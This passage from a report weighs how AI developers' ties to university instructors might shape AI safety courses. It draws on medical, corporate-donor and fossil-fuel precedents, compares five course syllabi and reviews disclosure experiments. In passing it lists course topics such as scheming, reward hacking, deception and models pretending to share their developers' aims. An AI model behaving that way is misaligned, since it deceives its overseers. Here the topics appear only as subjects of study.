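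The students won a rule that all professors and lecturers must disclose their industry ties in class. One professor's disclosure listed 47 companies. The dean, Jeffrey Flier, also ordered a review of the school's policies. In *Conflicts of Interest and Academic Industry Relationships*, Flier (2009) acknowledged that financial conflicts could threaten the integrity of the school's teaching as well as its research and patient care.

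A class can easily miss a conflict of interest. Zerden's classmates learned of this one only because he became suspicious. Barak's students at Harvard, by contrast, could read about his job at OpenAI on the course page. But nobody appears to have compared the pharmacology lecture with the medical evidence of the time. The consulting fees may have made the professor dismissive about side effects, or the professor may have sincerely thought the drugs' benefits far outweighed them and been hired for that reason.

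### Gift restrictions and later prescribing

American medical schools were also restricting what companies could give to students and staff. The share that banned all gifts and industry-funded meals rose from 13% in 2008 to 53% in 2011–12, according to American Medical News (2013).

*Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing* (King, Essick and colleagues, 2013) examined American pharmacy records from July 2008 to March 2009 to find out whether such rules had a lasting effect on prescriptions of three new psychiatric drugs: a stimulant, an antipsychotic and an antidepressant. None was a major advance on older drugs of the same type, so a preference for the new one might reflect marketing more than medical need.

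The researchers found 14 medical schools that had restricted gifts by 2004. Comparing these schools' graduates with other doctors was not enough to show the restrictions' effect, because schools that acted early might differ in other ways. Comparing each school's graduates from before and after the restriction was not enough either, because the later graduates were also younger, and younger doctors might prescribe differently.

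A difference-in-differences design deals with both problems. It measures the change at schools with a restriction, then subtracts the change over the same years at schools without one. King and colleagues compared graduates of schools with earlier restrictions to graduates of 20 schools that restricted gifts only in 2008, after the second group had left. They matched the two groups by graduation year, specialty and prescription volume.

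For example, the new stimulant made up 7.4% of stimulant prescriptions by doctors who had graduated before their school restricted gifts, and 5.9% by those who graduated afterwards, a fall of 1.5 percentage points. In the comparison group, the share was 8.3% among earlier graduates and 9.1% among later ones, a rise of 0.8 points. The difference between these two changes, 2.3 points, measures the effect of the restriction only if prescribing would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups.

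King and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, adjusted for differences such as the doctor's specialty and how the patient paid. An odds ratio of 0.44 means the odds of choosing the new drug over an older one were 56% lower with the restriction than without it. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

| New drug | All 14 schools | Schools with a restriction by 2002 | Schools with clear limits on the value of gifts |
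|---|---|---|---|
| Lisdexamfetamine (stimulant) | 0.44 (0.22–0.88) | 0.21 (0.09–0.51) | 0.40 (0.18–0.88) |
| Paliperidone (antipsychotic) | 0.25 (0.07–0.85) | 0.20 (0.04–0.96) | 0.21 (0.06–0.72) |
| Desvenlafaxine (antidepressant) | 1.54 (0.79–3.03) | 0.82 (0.35–1.92) | 1.00 (0.47–2.12) |

Doctors who had trained under a gift restriction were less likely to choose two of the three new drugs. For the antidepressant, King and colleagues found no significant effect in any comparison. The effect on the stimulant was larger at schools that had restricted gifts earlier, where students had spent at least half their training under the policy. One would expect this if the restrictions were responsible.

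The range for the antipsychotic is wide because only 102 of the 1,172 doctors in that comparison prescribed the new drug at all. For the stimulant, the raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.71, so much of the published effect depends on the statistical adjustments. The raw odds ratio for the antipsychotic is about 0.25, the same as the adjusted figure.

The cause is also uncertain. Some schools may have taught students about drug marketing when they introduced the restriction, and King and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two. Graduates may also have gone on to hospitals with similar policies. But many of the 14 schools had acted because of state laws or military regulations, so it is less likely that they were simply more sceptical of industry to begin with.

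One of the four researchers disclosed a grant from a charity that supported the national scorecard of medical schools' conflict-of-interest policies. That interest would tend to favour a finding that the policies worked.

The study is good evidence that a medical school's rules can affect what its graduates do four or five years later. Its main limitation for AI safety courses is that it was about gifts from sales representatives. It did not compare students whose lecturers had consulting contracts with students whose lecturers had none, so it does not show how much such contracts change what students learn.

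### How medical students saw the industry

Many medical students had far more contact with companies than AI safety students are likely to have. *Medical Students' Exposure to and Attitudes about the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Austad, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2011) reviewed 32 studies of about 9,850 students. In one survey at several American schools, third-year students encountered drug marketing once a week on average. In one study, 93% of third-year students said a superior had asked or required them to attend a lunch paid for by a company, which would have been hard to refuse for a student who wanted a good reference.

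Between 67% and 92% of students in clinical training, depending on the study, said that companies' teaching was biased, although many still found it useful. In most studies that asked, almost two-thirds of students believed that they were immune to the influence of gifts, promotion or sales representatives. At one Italian school, 71% of students thought that contact with representatives influenced doctors, but only 24% thought that it affected their own behaviour. Many students were probably overconfident about their ability to resist influence.

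In eight of the studies, students with more exposure to companies viewed them more favourably, though the relationship was often weak. In a national American survey, students with more exposure were less likely to believe that company teaching was biased and influenced prescribing, but the correlation was weak (−0.171) and accounted for about 3% of the variation between students. These correlations also don't show which came first, since students who already liked the companies may have gone to more of their events.

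Restricting contact did not always change attitudes much. In the same survey, students at hospitals that limited marketing had about half as much exposure to it as other students but were only slightly more sceptical, scoring 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43. A separate comparison of two medical schools found a larger gap. Students at the school with the stricter policy scored 0.55, compared with 0.42 at the other, though other differences between the schools could explain this.

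Data on the longer-term effects of policies and of teaching about industry influence are limited, according to a more recent review, *Teaching medical students how to interact with the pharmaceutical industry*.

Lecturers with no industry ties may also pass on bias from the research they teach. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, is an updated review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines medical evidence. It covered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with research funded in other ways. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results for a product's effectiveness 27% more often and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. Flaws measured by standard checks of the studies' methods did not explain the difference. Companies' choice of which comparisons to test may be part of the reason. This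 evidence is much stronger than any that exists for AI research, but it concerns research rather than teaching.

### A bank that chose a novel

Some donors have directly decided what students must read. BB&T, an American bank, paid for university courses on what it called the "moral foundations of capitalism". Its chairman, John Allison, admired Ayn Rand, whose novel *Atlas Shrugged* celebrates free markets and condemns government interference. Lubove and Staley (2011) reported in *Professor of Practice John Allison Discusses Ayn Rand Grants* that he wanted to counter what he saw as hostility to capitalism in universities.

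*BB&T, Atlas Shrugged, and the Ethics of Corporation Influence on College Curricula* (Beets, 2015) reports that more than 60 colleges and universities accepted grants averaging $1.1 million from the foundation of the bank BB&T. The foundation typically required a new course that included discussion of the novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Many agreements also provided for professorships, speaker series, scholarships or free copies of the book.

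Guilford College in North Carolina received $500,000. According to an article published by the AAUP, Allison's letter confirming the grant specified that students on the new course must read the novel "in its entirety". The college also agreed to give a copy to every third-year student of business or economics until 2019. McClatchy reported that a Guilford professor who opposed the grant said this made the novel the only book Guilford's curriculum required.

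After lecturers objected at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte and at Western Carolina University, the bank agreed to let instructors decide whether to teach the novel. Beets also cites news reports that the faculty of Meredith College rejected the bank's money in 2006, and that the University of Kentucky's business school negotiated an exemption from the Rand requirement in 2015.

In another AAUP article, officials at three other institutions said they had encountered no intrusive conditions. At Clemson and two other universities where the grants did affect teaching, staff were satisfied with the faculty's part in reviewing the courses. But lecturers could object only to terms they knew about, and universities often made these agreements without the lecturers' knowledge, according to Inside Higher Ed's report on Beets's paper. The agreements had largely ended by 2015.

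The grants clearly show that a donor can put a particular book on a reading list. The book's effect on students is less clear, because some lecturers may have taught it alongside its critics and there appears to be no study of whether students came to share Rand's views. Open Philanthropy's grants for courses on AI and other catastrophic risks were smaller, and they were much less restrictive because applicants wrote their own reading lists. No AI developer is publicly known to have demanded that a university assign a particular text.

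### Koch money at George Mason University

Donors can also influence teaching by helping to choose the teachers. In April 2018 George Mason University, a public university in Virginia, released agreements with the Charles Koch Foundation, which supports free-market economics. *Donor Influence at George Mason Finally Exposed* reports that the agreements dated from 2003 to 2011 and created professorships linked to the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at the university. The report is by UnKoch My Campus, which campaigns against the foundation's influence on universities.

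Under these agreements, a committee of five chose each professor, and the donor could name two of its members. CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university* adds that the foundation had similar rights over advisory boards, which could recommend dismissing a professor who failed to meet standards. To appoint a professor, the donor's two nominees needed to persuade only one of the other three committee members. A committee like this could create the selection effect that Holman and Bruner describe, even if the people it hired taught only what they sincerely believed.

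For years George Mason University denied that Koch money restricted its independence. In 2014 its president, Ángel Cabrera, wrote that academic freedom was "never for sale. Period." Four years later he admitted that the agreements "fall short of the standards of academic independence" he expected, but maintained that donors had not controlled academic decisions. As with Facebook's ethics institute in Munich, outsiders who relied on the university's assurances would have missed important terms of the gift.

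The university released the documents to a former student after a long dispute over access. The Charles Koch Foundation replied that the agreements were old and inactive, and that its newer ones contained no such provisions. It has since published some of its contracts, including the *George Mason University Foundation Gift Agreement* (2018), a seven-year agreement to support the economics department.

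An internal committee later reviewed hundreds of the university's gift agreements and reported nothing "egregious". But UnKoch My Campus' *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018) argued that the committee's findings confirmed a widespread pattern of donor influence.

A donor may not need formal powers to be kept informed about hiring. The released emails also concerned the university's law school, which had received $20 million from an anonymous donor. CBS News reported that the dean told the donor's representative, Leonard Leo, about a unanimous faculty vote to hire someone, and Leo replied "Great!" His reply came after the vote, so it could not have affected the result. But a dean who regularly reports appointments to a donor may start to consider how the donor will react before an appointment is made.

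Neither set of documents establishes what happened in lectures. To measure the effect on teaching, someone would have to compare the courses of professors chosen under these agreements with those of colleagues hired in the usual way.

### Fossil fuel companies

Oil and gas companies have given universities large sums, but hardly anyone has studied the effect on students. Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues (2024), in *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education*, found 35 publications on the industry's ties to universities in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Fourteen were academic works and 21 were reports by civil society groups, many of which campaign against such ties. Only three of the academic works evaluated the consequences of the ties, and only one of those was about students.

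In that 2023 study of Texas A&M University's campus in Qatar, Al-Saleh and Vora interviewed students and studied documents. Students described mixed messages from the university, which promoted sustainability while encouraging them to major in petroleum engineering, work for oil and gas companies and make the industry greener from within. Al-Saleh and Vora argued that this "petro-education" channelled students' interest in alternatives to fossil fuels back towards the industry. The study had no comparison campus without industry ties, and students at an engineering school in a gas-exporting country might have chosen these careers anyway.

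Companies have also helped to design courses. Hiltner and colleagues cite reports that BP, Shell and Equinor advised Oxford, Edinburgh and University College London on degrees in geoscience and engineering. At the University of Western Australia, dozens of industry representatives helped to develop and teach a degree in oil and gas engineering. Such advice may simply help graduates find jobs, but it is more worrying if the same degree is supposed to cover whether the industry should keep expanding.

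The evidence is again stronger for research than for teaching. Almond and colleagues compared reports from university energy centres. They found that reports from centres at MIT, Stanford and Harvard with substantial fossil fuel funding were more favourable to natural gas, and less favourable to renewable energy, than reports from centres less dependent on such funding. The reports from the fossil-funded centres were indistinguishable in tone from those of gas industry associations. Jennie Stephens, one of Hiltner's co-authors, told Grist that the money did not necessarily compromise individual studies, but directed research towards responses to climate change that preserved the status quo.

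In *A tale of two discourses*, Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens (2026) compared 39 policies from 32 leading British and American universities with 50 news articles about fossil fuel funding. The industry was the most prominent subject in the articles, but only three of the policies named it, though a general conflict-of-interest policy can cover oil companies without naming them. One researcher did all the coding, and the team did not examine how universities applied their policies. The study covered research funding and did not measure teaching.

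The amount of money is also uncertain. *A Billion Little Lies* (2026), a press release about the paper from the campaign coalition CAAD, says the industry has given universities more than $1 billion since 2010. The paper doesn't give this total, which seems to combine separate estimates of about $700 million for the United States and $300 million for Europe. Ceccon and colleagues attribute the American sum to Exxon alone, whereas Hiltner and colleagues attribute a similar sum, $770 million, to six companies and their associated foundations.

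### How far the comparison holds

The Harvard pharmacology lecture is the closest match to an AI safety course with developer ties, because in both an expert assesses products while taking money from companies that make them. If a university in either field excluded everyone with industry ties, it would lose some of its best-informed lecturers.

Students in both fields may later make decisions that affect other people. A doctor chooses drugs for patients, and an AI safety graduate may help decide whether a model is safe enough to release or advise a government on how to regulate it. But AI safety graduates are more likely to join the companies they studied, whereas most doctors do not go to work for drug companies. AI developers can therefore also influence graduates as employers, which would make the effect of a course harder to isolate.

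Researchers would also struggle to repeat King and colleagues' study with AI safety graduates. Every prescription records a choice between a new drug and an older one, and pharmacies hold millions of these records. These graduates make no such choice that researchers could count, and experts disagree about which choices would be right. A student who leaves a course convinced that OpenAI's safety methods are promising may have absorbed the company's bias or may have understood the evidence correctly.

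AI developers probably also want different things from students than drug companies do. A drug company can profit directly when a student becomes a doctor and prescribes its product, but a class of 70 will not buy enough AI subscriptions to matter to OpenAI. A developer has more to gain from recruits, a good reputation and a generation of experts who accept its approach to safety. In this respect, the engineering students in Qatar may be a better comparison than medical students. They could acknowledge climate change and still learn to respond to it by improving the oil industry from within. Similarly, AI safety students may learn to make advanced models safer without asking whether anyone should build them.

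The comparison with medicine is weakest on how openly companies discuss risks. In one study that Austad and colleagues reviewed, students who had met drug sales representatives said the representatives covered side effects and other risks inadequately or not at all. Frontier AI developers are more open about the dangers of their technology in general. The medical evidence is therefore more relevant to what their employees teach about their own company's models and safeguards, where an unfavourable comparison could lose the company customers or credibility.

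## Do courses with developer ties neglect catastrophic risks?

Critics of developer involvement in AI safety courses disagree about which risks the companies would want courses to neglect. Some expect instructors with company ties to play down catastrophic risks, while others expect them to dwell on those risks at the expense of near-term harms. Each group would look for a different gap in a syllabus, so published syllabi offer a rough test of both concerns.

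### The worry that courses will avoid catastrophe

One reader raised the first worry in a comment on *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, Roy Rinberg's account of Barak's 2025 course. The reader was glad that Harvard had taught the subject, but noted that OpenAI had said on its alignment blog that it wants to develop and deploy AI capable of recursive self-improvement. The reader considered this at least as dangerous as building "mirror life" (synthetic bacteria made of mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognise), and perhaps something nobody should do. The reader feared that courses close to OpenAI would dismiss such concerns and focus on the "real risks", typically short-term harms that could make AI companies look bad.

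One person replied that an instructor can associate with a developer and still teach well, provided that students learn how controversial this choice is, or at least that many reasonable people consider what AI companies do highly irresponsible. This person "somewhat" trusted that Barak had handled it reasonably. Barak's conflict-of-interest note does not meet that standard. It discloses his job and invites complaints but does not mention that anyone objects to OpenAI's work, though he may have told students this in class.

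The other reply, about selection effects, was that computer science departments rarely let people who are very worried about catastrophic risks teach AI safety. If that is right, Barak's OpenAI job makes little difference, because without it the department would probably still have picked someone with similar opinions. Comparing existing courses cannot test this, because the comparison leaves out courses that were never taught. MIT AI Alignment runs a reading group that covers evidence of misalignment and "threat models" outside the formal curriculum, which is compatible with this view.

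*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, a November 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, extends the worry to people who don't work for a developer. It argues that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are "roughly its sole funder", so researchers avoid criticising the company for fear of losing grants or career opportunities. The funding claim is exaggerated, because most of the money Coefficient Giving has given away came from a Facebook fortune. The center is also a party to the dispute, since it led a public statement against Anthropic that more than 1,000 people signed. But if researchers do hold back criticism, even instructors with no developer ties will have less of it to assign.

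### The worry that courses will dwell on catastrophe

An older, opposite complaint is that universities focus too much on catastrophic risks. In July 2023 Nitasha Tiku reported in the Washington Post article *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* that philanthropists with technology fortunes were paying for student groups and research devoted to AI catastrophe. Critics told her this drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias. The philanthropists' grants for university courses had a similar emphasis.

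More recent critics have looked at investors as well as philanthropists. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), published two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, described an "intelligence explosion" as one of the promises of the AI boom. Salvaggio also noted that Anthropic had commissioned METR's report on how much AI was speeding up its research, and had redacted the evidence METR found most useful. The Center for AI Safety, which takes catastrophe far more seriously than most people who make this complaint, also thinks Anthropic appears to have used its progress towards recursive self-improvement to attract investors.

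Developers discuss catastrophic risks openly. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". According to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the company's investor prospectus warned that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". By then, OpenAI had announced that it would pause training of its most advanced models because of safety concerns.

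An employee of either company who lectures on catastrophic risks is therefore repeating what the employer says in public. The first worry depends on the companies wanting silence on the subject, and their public statements make that less likely.

### Five syllabi, session by session

The table below compares five course schedules, with each session assigned to one column by its published title and listed topics. "Catastrophic" sessions are mainly about a route to mass death or loss of human control, including scheming and recursive self-improvement. "Near-term" sessions are mainly about a near-term harm, and include those on economic effects because job loss is such a harm. "Methods" sessions cover techniques and concepts that apply to both, such as interpretability, jailbreaks and training. The last column holds introductions, student presentations, general governance sessions, and sessions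 that mix categories or have no clear subject.

| Course | Does the instructor work for a developer? | Sessions | Catastrophic | Near-term | Methods | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard CS 2881R, autumn 2025 | Yes | 13 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Harvard CS 2881R, autumn 2026 (first six lectures) | Yes | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Princeton COS 598A, spring 2025 | None listed | 12 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
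| Stanford CS120, autumn 2025 | None listed | 18 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 5 |
| Oxford AI Safety and Alignment, October 2025 | None listed | 12 topics | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Oxford's course lasted only five days, so its row counts the 12 lecture topics from the four teaching days. It leaves out the guest day, for which the page lists no topics. Stanford's row omits two optional sessions for project work.

Harvard was the only one of the four universities whose instructor worked for a developer, but judging by the timetable, its course did not neglect catastrophic risk. It gave whole sessions to the subject, while Princeton and Stanford did not. The 2025 schedule has one session on recursive self-improvement and another on scheming, reward hacking and deception. In 2026 Barak again gave a session to recursive self-improvement, this time with Daniel Kokotajlo as one of the speakers.

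It is less clear how the course discussed this. The 2025 schedule included the question of whether AI research is an "AI-complete" task, roughly one that would need AI as broadly capable as people. It listed 13 resources, with titles mostly about whether AI progress could accelerate sharply, how fast, and with what economic effects. None of the titles is about whether anyone should try to prevent it. The student notes, *cs 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement*, also begin with attempts to model when growth in AI capabilities would become self-reinforcing. A class can learn a good deal about the speed of an intelligence explosion without considering the reader's main point, that building such systems may be indefensible.

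According to a summary of student feedback that Rinberg obtained from ChatGPT, the course had helped students tell "speculative concerns" from "concrete technical challenges". They may have learned to think more precisely about distant risks, or to take them less seriously. The summary does not name the concerns they now considered speculative.

### How much the counts depend on the rule

Session titles don't show everything a course covers. Henderson's Princeton seminar has no session in the catastrophic column, but its suggested readings include *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how a model could acquire its own aims and pretend to share its developers'. The seminar also offered students a paper on the danger that language models would escalate military conflicts. At Stanford, Max Lamparth described CS120 as mostly about current solutions and their limitations, with some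 discussion of future risks. The title of one of his lectures, "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype", suggests present-day problems but includes no specific harm, so the lecture counts as unclear. Counting it as near-term would raise Stanford's total from one to two.

What counts as "catastrophic" is also disputable. The computer scientist Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he and his co-authors define a major AI-enabled terrorist event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds from laws on frontier AI. A jailbroken model could plausibly contribute to an event of that size, but permanent loss of human control would take far more.

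A broader rule could also put sessions on attacks against models, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), cyberattacks, military or dual-use applications, and scalable oversight in the catastrophic column. The column would then include five of Oxford's 12 topics, two of Harvard's six sessions in 2026 and four of its 13 in 2025, three of 12 at Princeton, and three of 18 at Stanford. These totals are much higher, but the order of the courses stays the same, with Harvard and Oxford ahead of Princeton and Stanford.

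This does not mean that working for OpenAI makes an instructor more likely to teach about catastrophic risks. Under the narrow rule, three of the 49 sessions at Harvard, Princeton and Stanford covered such risks. If those three had been distributed at random, all of them would have fallen at Harvard about one time in 19. But the sessions were not chosen independently. An instructor plans a whole course at once, and Barak planned both Harvard courses, so this is a comparison of three people. Oxford is also a counterexample, because Fazl Barez lists no developer job and covered scheming on two of his four teaching days.

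The comparison courses also have developer ties. Barak spoke at Princeton, and Nicholas Carlini lectured at Harvard, Princeton and Stanford in the same year. No second coder has checked the table. Harvard's schedule is enough to refute the claim that a developer's employee will always leave catastrophe off the timetable, but these schedules can't show how courses with developer ties usually differ from others. That would require schedules from dozens of courses, and lecture recordings to show what was covered under each title.

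Other courses vary just as much. In *Safety in Generative AI*, Wang (2025) of UC San Diego thanks the AI company Thinking Machines for giving students access to Tinker, its tool for training models, and states that sponsors do not influence content. The opening lecture lists "Existential Threats of AI" under safety risks, alongside jailbreaks, deepfakes and data poisoning. Aaron Roth's 2026 course at the University of Pennsylvania, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, has five units of theory, and none of their titles mentions either kind of harm. The course does include the "off-switch game", a mathematical model of when a machine would let a person turn it off. The Fields Institute covers power-seeking in a week on decision theory. It also recommends Barak's lecture notes, among others, so an instructor's choices can spread to courses in which the instructor's employer has no part.

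### Whether catastrophe crowds out other harms

A session on scheming leaves less time for topics such as bias, so teaching catastrophic risks could crowd out near-term harms in any course. In this small sample, however, it seems to have displaced sessions on methods more than sessions on near-term harms. Near-term harms took up 15% of Harvard's sessions in 2025, compared with 8% at Princeton and 6% at Stanford. Methods took up 38% at Harvard, 58% at Princeton and 67% at Stanford.

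Bias is the most conspicuous absence from Barak's schedule. In *Call for suggestions*, he had listed it with arms races and surveillance among the problems he hoped to cover. The schedule has a session on surveillance and military uses, but no session title mentions bias. The session titles at Princeton, Stanford and Oxford don't mention bias or fairness either, so the omission may not be due to his working for a developer.

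The Stanford course *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) opens with an argument about catastrophe. Students have to read both *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI progress runs out of control, and *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society more slowly, as earlier technologies did. The course also has a lecture on bias, discrimination and fairness, with six readings, and another on disinformation and democracy. Students would almost certainly notice that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

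Research offers some support for the second worry. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss and colleagues, identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It compared the output of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that of six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, declined.

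This is half of what we would expect if the second worry were right. The companies did move away from some near-term harms, but work on alignment and testing is not the same as work on catastrophic scenarios. Much of it is about making chatbots follow instructions or refuse requests for scam letters, and would mostly count as methods in the table above. Universities did only slightly better on high-risk uses such as medicine, so an instructor who avoided company papers would still find relatively little to assign on them. Companies may also favour testing before release because they can do it without sharing data about their users, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody there cared about catastrophe.

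The psychological version of the worry is that people who hear about existential risks from AI will stop caring about immediate harms such as biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then measured their concern about various risks.

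In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, participants generally worried much more about immediate harms than existential ones. Those who read headlines about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Because Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random and preregistered the study, this result is strong evidence against the idea that a brief warning of catastrophe makes people indifferent to other harms.

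The study is weaker evidence about teaching. Its participants read a few headlines in minutes, whereas a course lasts for months, and a respected lecturer may be more persuasive than a news story. The participants were also members of the public, not computer science students choosing a career. After a term studying scheming, a student could still be concerned about bias but decide to spend the next ten years working on scheming. If enough students did so, fewer researchers would work on near-term harms, even if people remained just as concerned about them. A follow-up could ask students before and after such a course how they would divide a research budget between the two kinds of risk, and check a few years later what they worked on.

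### Teaching a risk without its remedies

A course could spend half its sessions on loss of control but say little about how to prevent it, or leave students believing that the only answer is more research of the kind its guests do. Better training methods, more testing and closer monitoring suit developers, because the companies would carry them out themselves and could publish the results. Other remedies would let someone else restrict a developer or make it pay. A government could order a pause in development or require a licence to train or release a model, and courts could hold a developer liable for damage that its models cause.

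Anthropic can warn of recursive self-improvement and keep selling Claude, but it could lose a great deal if a regulator had the power to keep a new model off the market.

Developers do not oppose every remedy that would hurt their business. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt the development of the most advanced AI. A pause that bound every company could even help the one that was ahead. Mentioning a pause in class is therefore weak evidence that an instructor is independent. It would be stronger evidence if students discussed who could order a pause, what findings would justify it, and whether a company should stop when its rivals do not.

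The draft federal bill that Transformer described would license auditors rather than developers, but developers would have to hire an auditor and submit to regular audits. A congressional aide said the final version would require companies to do whatever the auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and AI safety advocates disagreed about whether that concession was acceptable. A lecturer could truthfully tell a class that developers might accept regulation without mentioning that the bill would also spare them from these state laws.

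None of the five schedules mentions a pause or licensing, and only Princeton's mentions liability. Henderson's session on 9 April 2025 was about concentrated power, liability and regulation. The suggested readings included a primer on when American developers could be liable for large-scale damage, and Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Three others were about antitrust law, including one that proposed an antimonopoly approach to governing AI. The following week's list included a paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, whose economic model supports adopting a transformative technology gradually while society learns about its dangers.

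Princeton's syllabus thus has no session on catastrophe by title, but it is the most specific of the five about remedies that would cost developers money. Harvard's does have catastrophe in a session title but is less specific about such remedies. Barak's job does not readily explain this, since Lamparth and Barez list no developer job and were no more specific than he was. Stanford gave AI governance half a session. Oxford covered "governance frameworks and coordination" and ran a policy exercise, either of which could have included a pause. Henderson's law degree is probably a better explanation for Princeton's session on liability than the absence of a second employer. Princeton's students chose which papers to debate from long lists or suggested their own, so they may never have debated Weil's.

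The 2025 Harvard schedule is unclear about the 13 November session, which is titled "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion" but lists domestic and international regulation, standards and audits as its topics. Either the title or the list is presumably left over from an earlier plan. If the class spent almost three hours on regulation, Harvard's course was closer to Princeton's than its session titles suggest. If it discussed emotional reliance instead, no session was mainly about regulation, though the one on economic impacts included policy responses to inequality. The diversity statement on Stanford's page probably came from another course, since it discusses writing about existential risk and longtermism and refers students to a professor who is not on the timetable. Instructors write these pages in a hurry and reuse old text, so a single line is weak evidence of what they taught.

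Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026 to prevent what they called an "unlawful path to disaster", the Center for AI Safety reported. The suit raises most of the questions a class on remedies would want to discuss, including whether a court should act before the harm occurs. An instructor employed by one of the defendants could still explain the dangers of advanced AI in as much detail as before, but would have good reason to be careful about saying whether the plaintiffs were right.

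## Which safeguards are available, and do they work?

An instructor whose employer is a defendant in such a lawsuit can at least tell the class. Disclosure is the easiest safeguard and the most common. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies rely on it. Instructors can also change how they run the class, and universities can restrict outside jobs, gifts and sources of funding. These measures take more effort, but some help even when students ignore a disclosure.

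### Disclosure

A useful disclosure would list any salary, shares, consulting fees, research grants and free computing from a developer, as well as the subjects the instructor has agreed to keep confidential. Barak's note at Harvard covered his job but not his pay or any shares. Even a complete disclosure doesn't make an instructor less grateful for a gift or less afraid of dismissal. It helps only if students or colleagues respond to it, for instance by treating some claims more sceptically or looking for a second opinion.

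*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people who receive advice make this adjustment. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be advisers or estimators. The estimators saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away, then guessed its value. The jars held $18.16 on average. The advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

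In all three groups, estimators earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, which gave them a conflict of interest. The researchers disclosed this conflict to estimators in only one of those two groups, in large bold type just below the advice. Advisers also recorded private estimates and could earn a bonus if these were accurate.

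| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

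The advice was worse with disclosure. Advisers suggested values about $7 above their private estimates when their conflict was disclosed, compared with about $3 when it was hidden. Estimators who knew of the conflict seemed to rely less on the advice. The gap between suggestion and guess was about $2.50 wider than in the hidden-conflict group, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). But the suggestions were $4 higher, so the extra caution was not enough. The estimators' errors were 30% larger than with a hidden conflict. They also earned 21% less, though the difference in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

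Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations. Advisers who expected estimators to discount their suggestions may have raised them to compensate. They may also have felt freer to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned. A lecturer who has announced a job at OpenAI could likewise feel entitled to be a little more enthusiastic about OpenAI's methods.

Most participants underestimated the value of the coin jars, so inflated advice could accidentally bring a guess closer to the truth, which may be why estimators did no worse with a hidden conflict than with none. In a second experiment, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses, which they could judge better. The same pairs worked together for four rounds, so estimators had some chance to learn how far to trust their advisers. The average suggestion was about $204,000 when the adviser gained from accuracy, $236,000 with a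 hidden conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly and their guesses tended to improve as a result, but Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the first experiment.

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews other experiments in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation, when people could punish bad advice, or when professional norms put clients first. Cain and Banker think these experiments made disclosure look too effective, because they made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying. Outside the laboratory, biased advice is usually defensible and often sincere.

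Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but his argument applies well to teaching. A lecturer who spends an hour on the strengths of OpenAI's methods and ten minutes on their flaws has not lied, and students will seldom learn by the end of term how well the methods worked. But lecturers, unlike Cain's anonymous advisers, have reputations to protect among their colleagues.

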